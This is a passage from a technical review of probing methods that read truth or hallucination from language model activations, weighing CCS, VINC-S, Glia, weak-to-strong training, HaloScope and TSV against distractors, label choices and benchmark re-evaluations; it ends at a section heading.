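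LIAR also provides a control. When the prompt asked for political leaning instead, every method tracked leaning more closely than correctness. The statements and both sets of labels were the same, so the methods could follow the prompt when it asked for the more salient feature.

Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from the results, so their explanation needs some caution. They suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, but they don't report the variance along each feature's direction. Without that measurement, the only evidence for the salience ranking is the damage it is meant to explain.

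Cluster-Norm, which normalises activations within clusters to remove distractors, didn't appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component probe when the prompt contained the professor's opinion. In the earlier random-word experiment, every prompt contained one of the same two words, which could easily produce two clusters. The professor's answer is a different number in each problem, and the relevant feature is which solution it matches. Activations may not cluster cleanly by that feature, although Canavan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

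### Labels from an easier task

The hybrid probe may have failed on LIAR because of the CCS loss, or because labels from number comparisons carry over poorly to checking political claims. A probe trained only on the easy labels, with no LIAR activations, also tracked political leaning more closely than correctness, so the labels were insufficient even without the unlabelled loss. In preliminary tests on GSM8K, training on other sets of simple statements gave similar results to training on number comparisons.

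Taking the labels from the easier task also makes the labelled loss less effective at stopping the probe from relying on a distractor. Statements comparing two numbers have no political leaning and don't mention a professor, so the distractor barely varies among them, and a probe can give it a large weight without making more mistakes on the labelled examples. If the labels came from the hard task, the professor would be wrong in half of the labelled examples, and relying on the professor would increase the loss.

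The two-coordinate model shows how large this effect can be. With unlimited labels from the same task, the concept axis remained the best direction until the weight on the entropy penalty reached about 2.8. If the distractor instead has the same value in every labelled example but still varies in the unlabelled ones, the best direction for a probe of length one starts to tilt away from the concept axis at a weight of about 0.2, even though the labels are just as plentiful and accurate.

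The results from LIAR and Civil Comments show that labels from outside the target task, even correct ones, can't be relied on to keep the probe tracking the target concept. They leave open whether a hybrid loss would fail with a few labels from the target task.

### Unbalanced and mixed unlabelled data

The unlabelled set can also weaken the target concept's signal if most of the examples belong to one class. If a fraction $p$ of the claims are correct, the variance that truth contributes to the pair differences after the mean subtraction in CCS is $4p(1-p)$ times its value in a balanced set. When 99% of the claims are correct, this factor is about 4%. A distractor that remains balanced keeps all its variance, so it could contribute more variance than truth even if its standard deviation were only a fifth of truth's in a balanced set.

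Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy labels alone exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's wording implies that the hybrid probe was among the methods that did not exceed 0.75. If so, adding the CCS loss on the unbalanced data reduced the AUROC by at least 0.12, which is the paper's clearest sign that an unlabelled term can make a labelled probe worse.

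The easy labels didn't carry over as well in the smaller model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the easy-label probe reached only 0.67, whereas CCS, which uses an unlabelled loss, reached 0.75 on a balanced set.

Performance was already low on balanced command data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length would be a distractor.

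CCS and the principal-component probe got much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but did as well as or better than usual when trained only on incorrect ones. The variance formula doesn't explain this difference. It predicts equal harm, since truth is constant in both cases. Perhaps the incorrect solutions varied in how obviously wrong they were, which left some contrast to find, but the paper doesn't establish the reason.

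Someone who combines activations from several datasets to get more unlabelled data could easily introduce a distractor by accident. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. They wanted probes to be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions, but CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics.

### Changing the weight of the labels

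EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a method called VINC-S in 2023 that combines labelled and unlabelled terms on the same kind of question. It looks for the unit vector that maximises

$$w^\top\big(\alpha A_{\text{conf}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{cons}}+\sigma A_{\text{sup}}\big)w.$$

The matrix $A_{\text{conf}}$ rewards high variance in the scores, $A_{\text{inv}}$ rewards similar scores for paraphrases of a statement, and $A_{\text{cons}}$ rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. The labelled term, $A_{\text{sup}}$, rewards a large difference between the average scores of true and false statements. Used alone, it gives the difference-in-means direction. The best $w$ is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights.

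In the two-coordinate example, the direction this objective selects can change abruptly as the labels' weight $\sigma$ increases. The variance is 2 along the concept axis and 10 along the distractor axis. If variance is the only unlabelled term and the class means are known exactly, the labelled term adds $\sigma$ to the concept's 2. The leading eigenvector is then the distractor axis when $\sigma$ is below 8 and the concept axis when it is above 8, so increasing the weight from 1 to 7 would not change the direction. With few labels, errors in the estimated means would make the change more gradual.

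The EleutherAI team tried many combinations of loss weights on the quirky models, again training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. The best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. The labelled term alone reached 0.63, and an equal mix of variance and negation consistency, without labels, reached 0.611. The labelled term helped somewhat, but seemed no better than the variance term. The team describes the empirical work as largely unsuccessful.

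These small differences are weak evidence about resistance to a distractor. Few other features apparently compete with truth on Alice's easy questions, and if the labelled and unlabelled terms favour nearly the same direction, changing their relative weight can't affect the result much. A more informative test would use the mixed data that reduced the accuracy of CCS, where the unlabelled term favours a feature other than truth.

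None of these experiments varied both the number of labels from the target task and the weight of the unlabelled loss with a planted distractor. A researcher could run this test on the GSM8K problems with a professor's opinion by labelling 8, 32 or 128 of them, increasing $\lambda$ from zero, and recording how closely the probe follows the correct solution and how closely it follows the professor. The worked model predicts that with more labels, $\lambda$ can be larger before the probe tilts towards the professor, and that with very few, the probe may already tilt that way when $\lambda$ is zero.

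### Labels first, then an unlabelled loss

*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (Scoville, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the two losses in sequence. Its method, Glia, first trains a probe briefly on a few labelled examples, then continues with a loss that uses no labels. The probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers, so it has no single direction, and the results only measure how well it predicts.

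For each example, the probe compares activations for two possible answers and produces probabilities $P$ and $1-P$. The unlabelled loss has two parts. One rewards high entropy, and the other is

$$\min(P,1-P)^{0.3},$$

which is lowest when the probe is certain. The two parts pull in opposite directions, and Scoville and colleagues include both to stop all the probabilities from collapsing to one half or to 0 and 1. This differs from the entropy penalty in the worked model, which only rewards confidence.

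Glia was tested on two collections of legal questions. The questions in CUAD are about whether contracts contain particular clauses, and those in Learned Hands are about which legal issues appear in online posts. Every prompt included six labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores for Glia and for a probe trained only on the six examples.

| Language model | CUAD, labels only | CUAD, Glia | Learned Hands, labels only | Learned Hands, Glia |
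|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.2 | 93.4 | 67.2 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3 | 75.9 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.9 | 81.7 | 57.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4 | 63.4 | 51.3 | 77.9 |
| DeBERTa | 56.9 | 60.4 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Glia did better in nine of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. With Mistral-7B on CUAD, it came within two points of a probe trained on half of the test set with correct labels. This is good evidence that adding unlabelled activations to a handful of labels can greatly improve results when the target is salient.

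The exception, Llama-3-8B on Learned Hands, shows that the labels can still matter. Glia scored 51.2 when the six examples were used to decide which side of the boundary corresponded to which answer, but 78.3 when Scoville and colleagues used the test labels to decide. Training with the unlabelled loss had apparently found a useful boundary for many of the questions, but the orientation chosen from the six examples was often wrong.

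The method also makes the target more salient before training the probe, by using descriptions such as "right to audit" and "no right to audit" in the contrast pairs instead of "yes" and "no". Without these descriptions, F1 on CUAD fell from 93.4 to 86.5 with Mistral-7B. Replacing its loss with the CCS loss lowered F1 only to 92.1. The wording of the answers therefore mattered more than the choice of unlabelled loss for Mistral-7B, although the reverse was true for Llama-3-8B.

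The comparison has other limitations. Glia keeps the most confident of nine probes, so it differs from the labels-only probe in more than its loss. Scoville and colleagues also trained Glia on the test examples, though without their labels, and used a different amount of labelled pretraining for each family of language models. They planted no distractor, so the scores don't show what would happen if the contract's length or style were more salient than the clause in question.

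### Confidence against weak labels

Researchers have used a similar combined loss to fine-tune whole language models. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns from correct labels and then labels examples for a larger model. The larger model may copy the small one's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) adds an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the larger model for trusting its own predictions. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the total loss as

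$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y_w)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\hat f(x)).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the larger model's prediction, $y_w$ is the small model's label, and CE is the cross-entropy between them. The hard pseudo-label $\hat f(x)$ is 1 if the larger model's probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025). The weight $\gamma$ rises from zero during training, so the larger model learns first from the weak labels and then increasingly from its own pseudo-labels.

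The small model performs worse than a larger model trained on correct labels, and the method is scored by the share of that gap it recovers. In language tasks where the two models differed most in size, the confidence loss raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the larger model trained on correct labels 90%, accuracy would rise from 67.5% to about 84%. With this loss, the larger models also copied fewer of the small model's errors.

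In some settings of the original experiments, the confidence loss helped little or reduced performance. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight improvement with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness dataset, using a weight of 0.2 for the confidence term.

As in self-training, the second term reinforces whatever the model already predicts. This helps if the model represents the task more strongly than it represents the small model's mistakes. If it represents a distractor more strongly than the task, the term could reinforce the distractor instead. Canavan and colleagues didn't include weak-to-strong methods in their stress tests, so the large gains don't show that the confidence loss would still work when the distractor is a professor's opinion or political leaning.

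### Letting the labels choose

Instead of adding the losses together, a researcher can use the unlabelled activations to propose several directions and the labels to choose among them. Canavan and colleagues tried this with 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, adding up their scores with weights based on the easy labels. If component $k$ has an AUROC of $a_k$ on the easy task, its weight is

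$$\frac{e^{(a_k-0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-0.5)/0.1}} .$$

A component with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. A distractor that doesn't vary in the easy task should be near chance, so this method gives it a low weight, whereas the labelled part of the hybrid loss is unaffected by it. But the weighting is soft. If one of 256 components had an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest were at chance, the rest would together still have 82% of the total weight.

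Canavan and colleagues also tried weighting the probes without labels. They added the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. This prevents probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out, but nothing in the method favours truth over another feature that many of the probes share.

Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that didn't track political leaning more closely than factual correctness on LIAR, but they failed like the other methods on Civil Comments. The written results don't distinguish the two kinds of weights on LIAR, so averaging over many components may have helped more than the labels did. Scaling the probes so that their scores all had equal variance removed the advantage of high-variance directions, but it made the ensembles worse on GSM8K with the professor's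 opinion, perhaps because it also amplified directions that contain mostly noise.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make the choice explicit. They train a neural network with several outputs, called heads, that must all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data. For heads $f_i$ with predictions $\hat y_i$, the loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{lab}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

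The mutual information $I$, measured on the unlabelled data, is zero when knowing one head's predictions doesn't help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead wouldn't work, because two heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix, so that no head gives every example the same label.

In the shop example, one head could learn sentiment and the other product type, and both would fit the four labelled reviews. Their predictions would differ on an angry review of a kettle, so labelling that one review would show which head to keep. To select such examples, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled data by how much the heads' predictions differ.

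Labelling examples on which the heads disagree makes much better use of labels than random sampling. If two heads disagree on 5% of examples, a researcher would need about 90 random labels for a 99% chance of including a disagreement. With no labelling errors, one label from the disagreements is enough to choose between two heads. Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough on a set of paired images where the first image was a distractor.

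They also tested the method on photographs of birds. In the labelled data, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land, while the unlabelled data included every combination. The method classified 82.4% of images correctly in the combination where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, apparently because both had learned the background. With four labels from the new data, the method beat two fine-tuning approaches that used 128 labels.

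The results were weaker on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the method reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. A competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy. The first method was right on 90.4% of tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 67.7% for ordinary pseudo-labelling.

All of these experiments trained networks on images, usually with a large labelled set for the first stage. That set ruled out most classifiers, leaving the bird and the background as the main candidates. Eight labels would rule out far fewer classifiers for a probe with 4,000 dimensions, so one head could learn length and the other topic, with neither learning the target concept. Using more heads would improve the chance that one of them learns it. Restricting the heads to a few hundred leading components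 would also help, provided the concept is among those components.

The researcher also has to be able to label the examples on which the heads disagree. This is easy for an angry review of a kettle, but for the hard tasks that Canavan and colleagues have in mind, people may be unable to tell which head is right. Labels from an easier task help only if the heads disagree on that task too.

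## Pseudo-labelling for hallucination detection, and its re-evaluation

Training on few labels and many unlabelled activations has its best reported results in detecting hallucinations, which are answers that read plausibly but are false or unsupported. In one experiment, training on 32 labelled answers and a few hundred unlabelled ones gave almost the same AUROC as training with labels for the whole training set. Later studies questioned how researchers in this area decide which answers are true, and some found much lower scores for one of the leading methods. This section gives AUROC as a percentage, as most of these papers do, so 50 is chance.

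### Pseudo-labels from distance to the centre

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, train a hallucination detector on a model's own unlabelled answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on each question and answer, take the last token's activation $f_i$ at one layer, and subtract the average activation.
2. Factorise the matrix of activations by singular value decomposition. This gives the principal components $v_1, v_2,\dots$ in order of decreasing variance, each with a singular value $\sigma_j$ that is larger when the variance is larger.
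3. Score each answer by its squared projections on the top $k$ components, $\zeta_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\sigma_j\,(f_i\cdot v_j)^2$.
4. Pseudo-label the answers that score above a threshold $T$ as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, then train a small neural network on these pseudo-labels.

Because of the squares, the score measures how far an answer lies from the centre of the data, but not on which side. Du and colleagues expect hallucinations to lie farther out because most answers are truthful. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the two class means are a distance $g$ apart along $v_1$, that both classes have the same variance there, and that a fraction $\pi$ of the answers are hallucinated. The centre of the data is then $\pi g$ from the truthful mean and $(1-\pi)g$ from the hallucinated one, so the average squared projection is larger for hallucinations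 by

$$(1-\pi)^2g^2-\pi^2g^2=(1-2\pi)\,g^2 .$$

With 20% hallucinations, the difference is $0.6g^2$. With 50%, it is zero, and above 50%, truthful answers score higher. A model that is wrong about half the time would therefore give useful pseudo-labels only if its hallucinations were more spread out than its truthful answers.

The top components must also be related to truth. If they followed an unrelated distractor, as in the two-coordinate model, the pseudo-labels would be random with respect to truth, and a classifier trained on them would learn nothing about it.

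The reported results are much better than that. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, HaloScope scored 78.6 with Llama-2-7B-chat. Trained on the same answers, a classifier with true labels scored 81.0 and CCS scored 68.0. The test set had only about 204 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly three points, and HaloScope may be as good as the labelled classifier on this dataset or several points worse. With a different random split, HaloScope scored 76.4.

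More unlabelled answers made little consistent difference to HaloScope's score, which was 73.3 with 100 answers, 76.1 with 200, 73.0 with 400 and 78.6 with all 512. Most of that variation could be noise.

The source of the pseudo-labels mattered more. Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on pseudo-labels from CCS and got 69.1. With pseudo-labels from semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers, they got 66.0. So training on pseudo-labels doesn't work well by itself, and HaloScope's projection score apparently carried information about truth in these activations. The trained classifier also did better than the projection score alone on all four datasets tested with this model, probably because some pseudo-label errors average out during training.

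Du and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotation, but they chose the layer, the number of components and the threshold by testing on 100 answers with known labels. When they added up the scores from all layers instead of using the best one, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 78.6 to 65.8. They attribute this to the top and bottom layers, where truthful and hallucinated answers are hard to separate. Someone with no labels would have to guess which layer to use, and could easily lose most of HaloScope's advantage over CCS.

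### Changing the activations before pseudo-labelling

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) use a few labels from the start. They argue that a language model's activations often fail to separate truthful answers from hallucinations because next-token training favours fluency over accuracy. Their method, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), therefore changes the activations before classifying them.

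TSV adds a single trained vector $v$ to the activation of every token at an early or middle layer, $h\leftarrow h+\lambda v$, with $\lambda=5$, and keeps the model's weights frozen. The vector can't separate truthful from hallucinated answers at that layer, because it shifts every activation by the same amount. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can affect the two kinds of answer differently by the final layer. TSV adds the vector only after the model has finished its answer, so the answer doesn't change.

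At the final layer, they scale the last token's activation to length one and call it $r$. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, also of length one, and the probability that the answer belongs to that class is

$$p(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\kappa\mu_c\cdot r}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\kappa\mu_{c'}\cdot r}},\qquad \kappa=10 .$$

Training starts with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for each of the other datasets. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ over 20 passes through these answers to make the correct labels more probable. After each step, each prototype moves 1% of the way towards the current average of its class. The trained model then pseudo-labels the unlabelled answers. Park and colleagues add the 128 answers with the most confident pseudo-labels to the labelled set and train for 20 more passes.

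### Optimal transport with two classes

Park and colleagues assign the pseudo-labels by optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the unlabelled answers to the two prototypes, with a fixed share of answers for each class. Let $p_{m,c}$ be the model's probability that answer $m$ belongs to class $c$, and let $q_{m,c}$ be the pseudo-label, which can be fractional. Up to constants, the method minimises

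$$-\sum_{m,c}q_{m,c}\log p_{m,c}-\varepsilon H(q),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the assignment. Each answer's two pseudo-label probabilities must add up to one, and the average pseudo-label must match the class proportions in the labelled set. The first term favours pseudo-labels that agree with the model, and the second keeps them from becoming completely hard.

The solution has the form $q_{m,c}\propto\beta_c\,p_{m,c}^{1/\varepsilon}$. The constants $\beta_c$ are the same for every answer, and a few rounds of rescaling find the values that give the required class proportions. With two classes, this amounts to ranking the answers by the model's score and choosing the cut-off that gives the required share of hallucinations. Setting $\varepsilon=0.05$ raises each probability to the 20th power. An answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore gets odds of about 3,300 to 1 before the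 constants shift the cut-off, so most pseudo-labels are nearly certain.

Fixing the proportions stops the classifier from putting almost every answer in one class, which is a risk when hallucinations are much rarer or much more common than truthful answers. But it doesn't change the ranking, so if the model has learned to rank answers by a distractor, the pseudo-labels will follow the distractor even when their proportions are correct.

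The exact class proportions mattered little. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 84.2 with proportions taken from the 32 labelled answers, 84.3 with the true proportions, and 83.2 with equal proportions. It was still 82.1 when Park and colleagues deliberately chose labelled answers with the proportions reversed.

### What the unlabelled answers add

With Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, TSV scored 84.2, close to the 85.5 it scored with labels for the whole training set. HaloScope scored 70.6 on the same model. SAPLMA, an ordinary probe that uses a small neural network, scored 78.2 with all the labels.

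Park and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes:

| Version of TSV | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector, few labels | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| No vector, few labels and pseudo-labels | 52.0 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Vector, few labels | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| Vector, few labels and pseudo-labels | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
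| Vector, all labels | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

On TruthfulQA, TSV's vector raises the AUROC by 28.7 points before any unlabelled answers are used. Adding the unlabelled answers raises it by another 3.3 points, but without the vector they change it only from 52.2 to 52.0. With the vector and 32 labelled answers alone, TSV already does better than HaloScope, and better than SAPLMA trained on all the labels. Most of TSV's lead therefore comes from using labels to change the activations.

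The smaller contribution from unlabelled answers is probably real. It appears on all four datasets, and TriviaQA has about 2,500 test questions, so the 3.2-point gain there is unlikely to be chance. Depending on the dataset, pseudo-labels close between half and nearly three quarters of the gap between training with a few labels and training with all of them. However, the version with pseudo-labels also trains for 20 extra passes, and there is no comparison with 40 passes on the labelled answers alone, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

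Self-training ruined a good probe in the two-coordinate model, where the activations were fixed. It probably helped here because TSV first pushes the two labelled classes apart, so self-training is less likely to turn the probe towards a distractor. On TruthfulQA, 95.3% of the 128 selected pseudo-labels were correct, so they increased a separation that the original labels had already produced.

This also means that TSV isn't evidence that the cluster assumption holds in the model's original activations. In Park and colleagues' plots of the final layer, truthful and hallucinated answers overlap before the vector is added and form separate groups afterwards, so the training creates the clusters. The clusters' positions also seem largely arbitrary. The prototypes start as random vectors, and the first phase updates them only about 20 times, by 1% each time, so a prototype can turn at most about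 12° from its starting direction. Training therefore mostly moves the answers towards the prototypes, rather than the prototypes towards existing groups.

The slow updates also call for caution about the rows without the vector. In those rows, the method can train only the prototypes, which stay close to random directions. The prototypes also classify activations from the final layer, where truth may be hard to detect. Scores near 50 show that this version fails, but they don't show that unlabelled answers would be useless to a good probe at a middle layer. SAPLMA's score of 78.2 shows that the unmodified activations contain considerable information about truth.

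The particular form of the vector is not essential either. Park and colleagues replaced it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, and kept the rest of their training procedure. This version scored 83.6 on TruthfulQA, although it trained 3.4 million parameters instead of about 4,000.

### When pseudo-labels stop helping

Pseudo-labels become less accurate as more are added, because the method has to accept less confident ones. On TruthfulQA, their accuracy fell from 98.4% with 64 pseudo-labels to 81.8% with the largest number tried, but the AUROC barely changed. On TriviaQA, the AUROC peaked at 84.0 with 128 pseudo-labels and fell to 81.0 with the largest number, about the same as with none.

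Very accurate pseudo-labels weren't the most useful either. The smallest set of pseudo-labels on TriviaQA was 100% correct, but it gave an AUROC of 78.3, below the 80.8 the method reached without pseudo-labels. The answers a classifier is most confident about are often the ones it already handles well, so they may add little information about the difficult cases.

Park and colleagues also flipped some of the correct pseudo-labels on TruthfulQA. With 25% of the pseudo-labels wrong, the AUROC fell from 84.2 to 81.3, still slightly above the score without pseudo-labels. This suggests that the method tolerates random mistakes. The experiment didn't test the systematic mistakes that a distractor produces, which all push the classifier towards the same wrong feature.

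### Counting all the labels

The figure of 32 labels excludes those that Park and colleagues used to tune the method. Like HaloScope, TSV has a validation set of 100 labelled answers for each dataset, which they used to choose the layer. They used the TruthfulQA validation set with Llama 3.1 8B to choose nine other settings, including the learning rate, the strength of the vector and the number of training passes, and applied those settings to the other datasets. Their best-known result is therefore for the model and dataset on which they tuned the method.

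Including validation labels, TSV used 132 labels on TruthfulQA and 164 on each of the other datasets. On TruthfulQA, the fully labelled version used about 500 labels for training and the same 100 for validation, so TSV used about one sixteenth as many training labels but a little under a quarter as many in total. The reduction is much larger on TriviaQA, where TSV used 164 labels compared with roughly 7,500.

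A researcher with 132 labels could also train an ordinary probe on all or most of them, keeping any others for validation. Park and colleagues compare TSV with ordinary probes trained on the full labelled set and with versions of their own method trained on few labels, but not with an ordinary probe trained on as few labels as TSV. Their results therefore can't show how much a researcher gains by choosing TSV over a simple probe at a well-chosen layer.

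### How the experiments decide what is true

Du et al. and Park et al. compared each answer with a reference answer using BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two texts are. They labelled an answer truthful if it scored above 0.5, and nobody read most of the answers to check whether they were true. This method can mislabel correct answers that are worded unusually and false answers that resemble the reference.

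*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem for ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words that two texts share in the same order. It didn't test HaloScope or TSV. It compared labels from ROUGE with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Three people also labelled 200 answers from a Mistral model. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 against their labels, and ROUGE had 0.57. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so ROUGE would probably score higher on a random sample.

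Changing the labels changed the detectors' measured performance. Perplexity, a simple detector, measures how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it. With Mistral on NQ Open, a set of questions from real Google searches, its AUROC was 85.2 with ROUGE labels and 58.4 with GPT-4o-mini's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%, which is still very large. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some scores rose, such as semantic entropy's with Llama on TriviaQA, which went from 76.9 to 83.2.

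Answer length is part of the explanation. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so a detector that responds to length appears to detect hallucinations. In a test with Mistral on NQ Open, repeating the same content raised the AUROC from 85.2 to 96.4 without changing the facts in the answers.

Length also predicted errors when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 72.1 with Llama and 71.3 with Mistral. EigenScore, which measures how much the activations vary between sampled answers, had 74.7 and 69.4, and its scores correlated strongly with length. Length is thus a distractor correlated with the target concept, so a detector that relies on it can predict hallucinations on similar data but still fail on long, correct answers.

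BLEURT is a more sophisticated measure than ROUGE, so these numbers don't carry over directly to HaloScope and TSV. Both papers include a check with a different measure. Du and colleagues found that HaloScope's score on TruthfulQA fell from 78.6 to 74.2 when they used ROUGE, and it still did better than the methods they compared it with. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, which is the more informative test:

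| Method, on TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, BLEURT | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 7B, BLEURT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.4 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 56.3 |
| HaloScope | 70.6 | 63.3 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| SAPLMA, all labels | 78.2 | 70.7 | 81.7 | 67.7 |
| TSV | 84.2 | 75.1 | 87.3 | 87.2 |

TSV had the highest score of the four methods under either judge. When the judge changed, it lost almost nothing with Qwen but nine points with Llama, so the often-quoted 84.2 depends considerably on BLEURT. HaloScope lost 18 points with Qwen, and with Llama it scored below perplexity, which needs no training. The change therefore weakens the case for HaloScope much more than the case for TSV.

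### Datasets that give the answer away

Even with accurate labels, a dataset can let a detector score well without detecting hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The leading detector's performance was largely due to a spurious correlation in the data, and when they controlled for it, the detector did no better than supervised linear probes. This finding does not cover HaloScope's or TSV's results on short questions.

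Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for such shortcuts with a control that has no access to a model's activations and measures only the overlap in wording between hallucinated and reference answers. The control scored 98 on HaluEval, where they describe the prompt as containing both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector that does equally well on that dataset may only be picking up differences in wording. Their own supervised probe, DRIFT, scored 96 on HaluEval in that format but only 62 when the model wrote its own answers.

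The experiments with HaloScope and TSV don't have this particular flaw, because the model wrote its own answers after seeing a question, or a question and a passage. Differences in wording between true and false answers could still affect the results, but the control's scores on prewritten pairs don't measure how much.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested HaloScope on Llama 3.3 70B. It scored between 48 and 51 on five datasets and 67 on the sixth, while SAPLMA reached 75 on TruthfulQA and 91 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. But they describe their HaloScope as scoring an answer by its reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the top components miss. The two quantities are complementary:

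$$\lVert f_i\rVert^2=\underbrace{\sum_{j\le k}(f_i\cdot v_j)^2}_{\text{projection on the top components}}+\underbrace{\lVert f_i-\hat f_i\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}},$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the activation rebuilt from the top $k$ components. The original HaloScope gives a high score when the projection is large, whereas this version gives one when the remainder is large. An answer far from the centre along $v_1$ could score high on one and low on the other. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

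The paper is also inconsistent in places. In its text, every detector scores between 43 and 57 on RAGTruth, but in its main table one scores 78 and another 39. The text-only control is supposed to be near chance on HaluBench, but it scores 77 in the table. The general warning about prompts that contain the answer doesn't depend on these numbers, but the exact ranking of the detectors might.

### HaloScope in a common benchmark

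*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about HaloScope. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, using the same generated answers for every detector and labels from GPT-4o-mini. Yixuan Li, who also publishes as Sharon Li, is an author of HaloScope, TSV and OpenHalDet, so the benchmark is less likely to use a careless or unsympathetic version of HaloScope. It doesn't include TSV.

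The table gives average AUROCs over the question-answering datasets for five of the detectors. MIND is a detector trained on activations without human labels.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 55.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| HaloScope | 60.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| MIND | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
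| SAPLMA, with labels | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

HaloScope did better than chance, but its average was 15–22 points below SAPLMA's. SAPLMA had the advantage of training on true labels for 60% of each dataset. HaloScope's classifier trains on its own estimates of which answers are hallucinated, and the original method uses true labels only to choose the layer, components and threshold. But the lack of training labels can't fully explain the gap, because perplexity doesn't train on labels either and did better than HaloScope with all four models.

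The results outside question answering were less one-sided. On Belebele, a multilingual reading test, HaloScope scored 69.7 with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 68.0 for SAPLMA. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was one point behind SAPLMA.

Several differences from the original experiments could explain why HaloScope did so much worse. By default, OpenHalDet averages the activations over all the tokens in the answer, whereas Du and colleagues use only the last token. It also uses newer models, labels from a different judge, and more varied datasets. The share of hallucinations differs between datasets and models, and HaloScope's score is sensitive to that share if the classes differ mainly in their means. The benchmark doesn't vary these factors one at a time, so it can't identify the cause, but it does show that HaloScope's near-supervised performance on TruthfulQA isn't typical of its performance elsewhere.

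MIND's results show that detectors trained without human labels can work. It nearly matched SAPLMA with two of the models and outperformed it with the other two. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found MIND near chance on most of their datasets, but they had reimplemented it with pseudo-labels based on entropy. As with HaloScope, performance can depend more on the source of the automatic labels, and how faithfully a study reproduces it, than on whether the labels are automatic.

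### Whether the learned feature transfers

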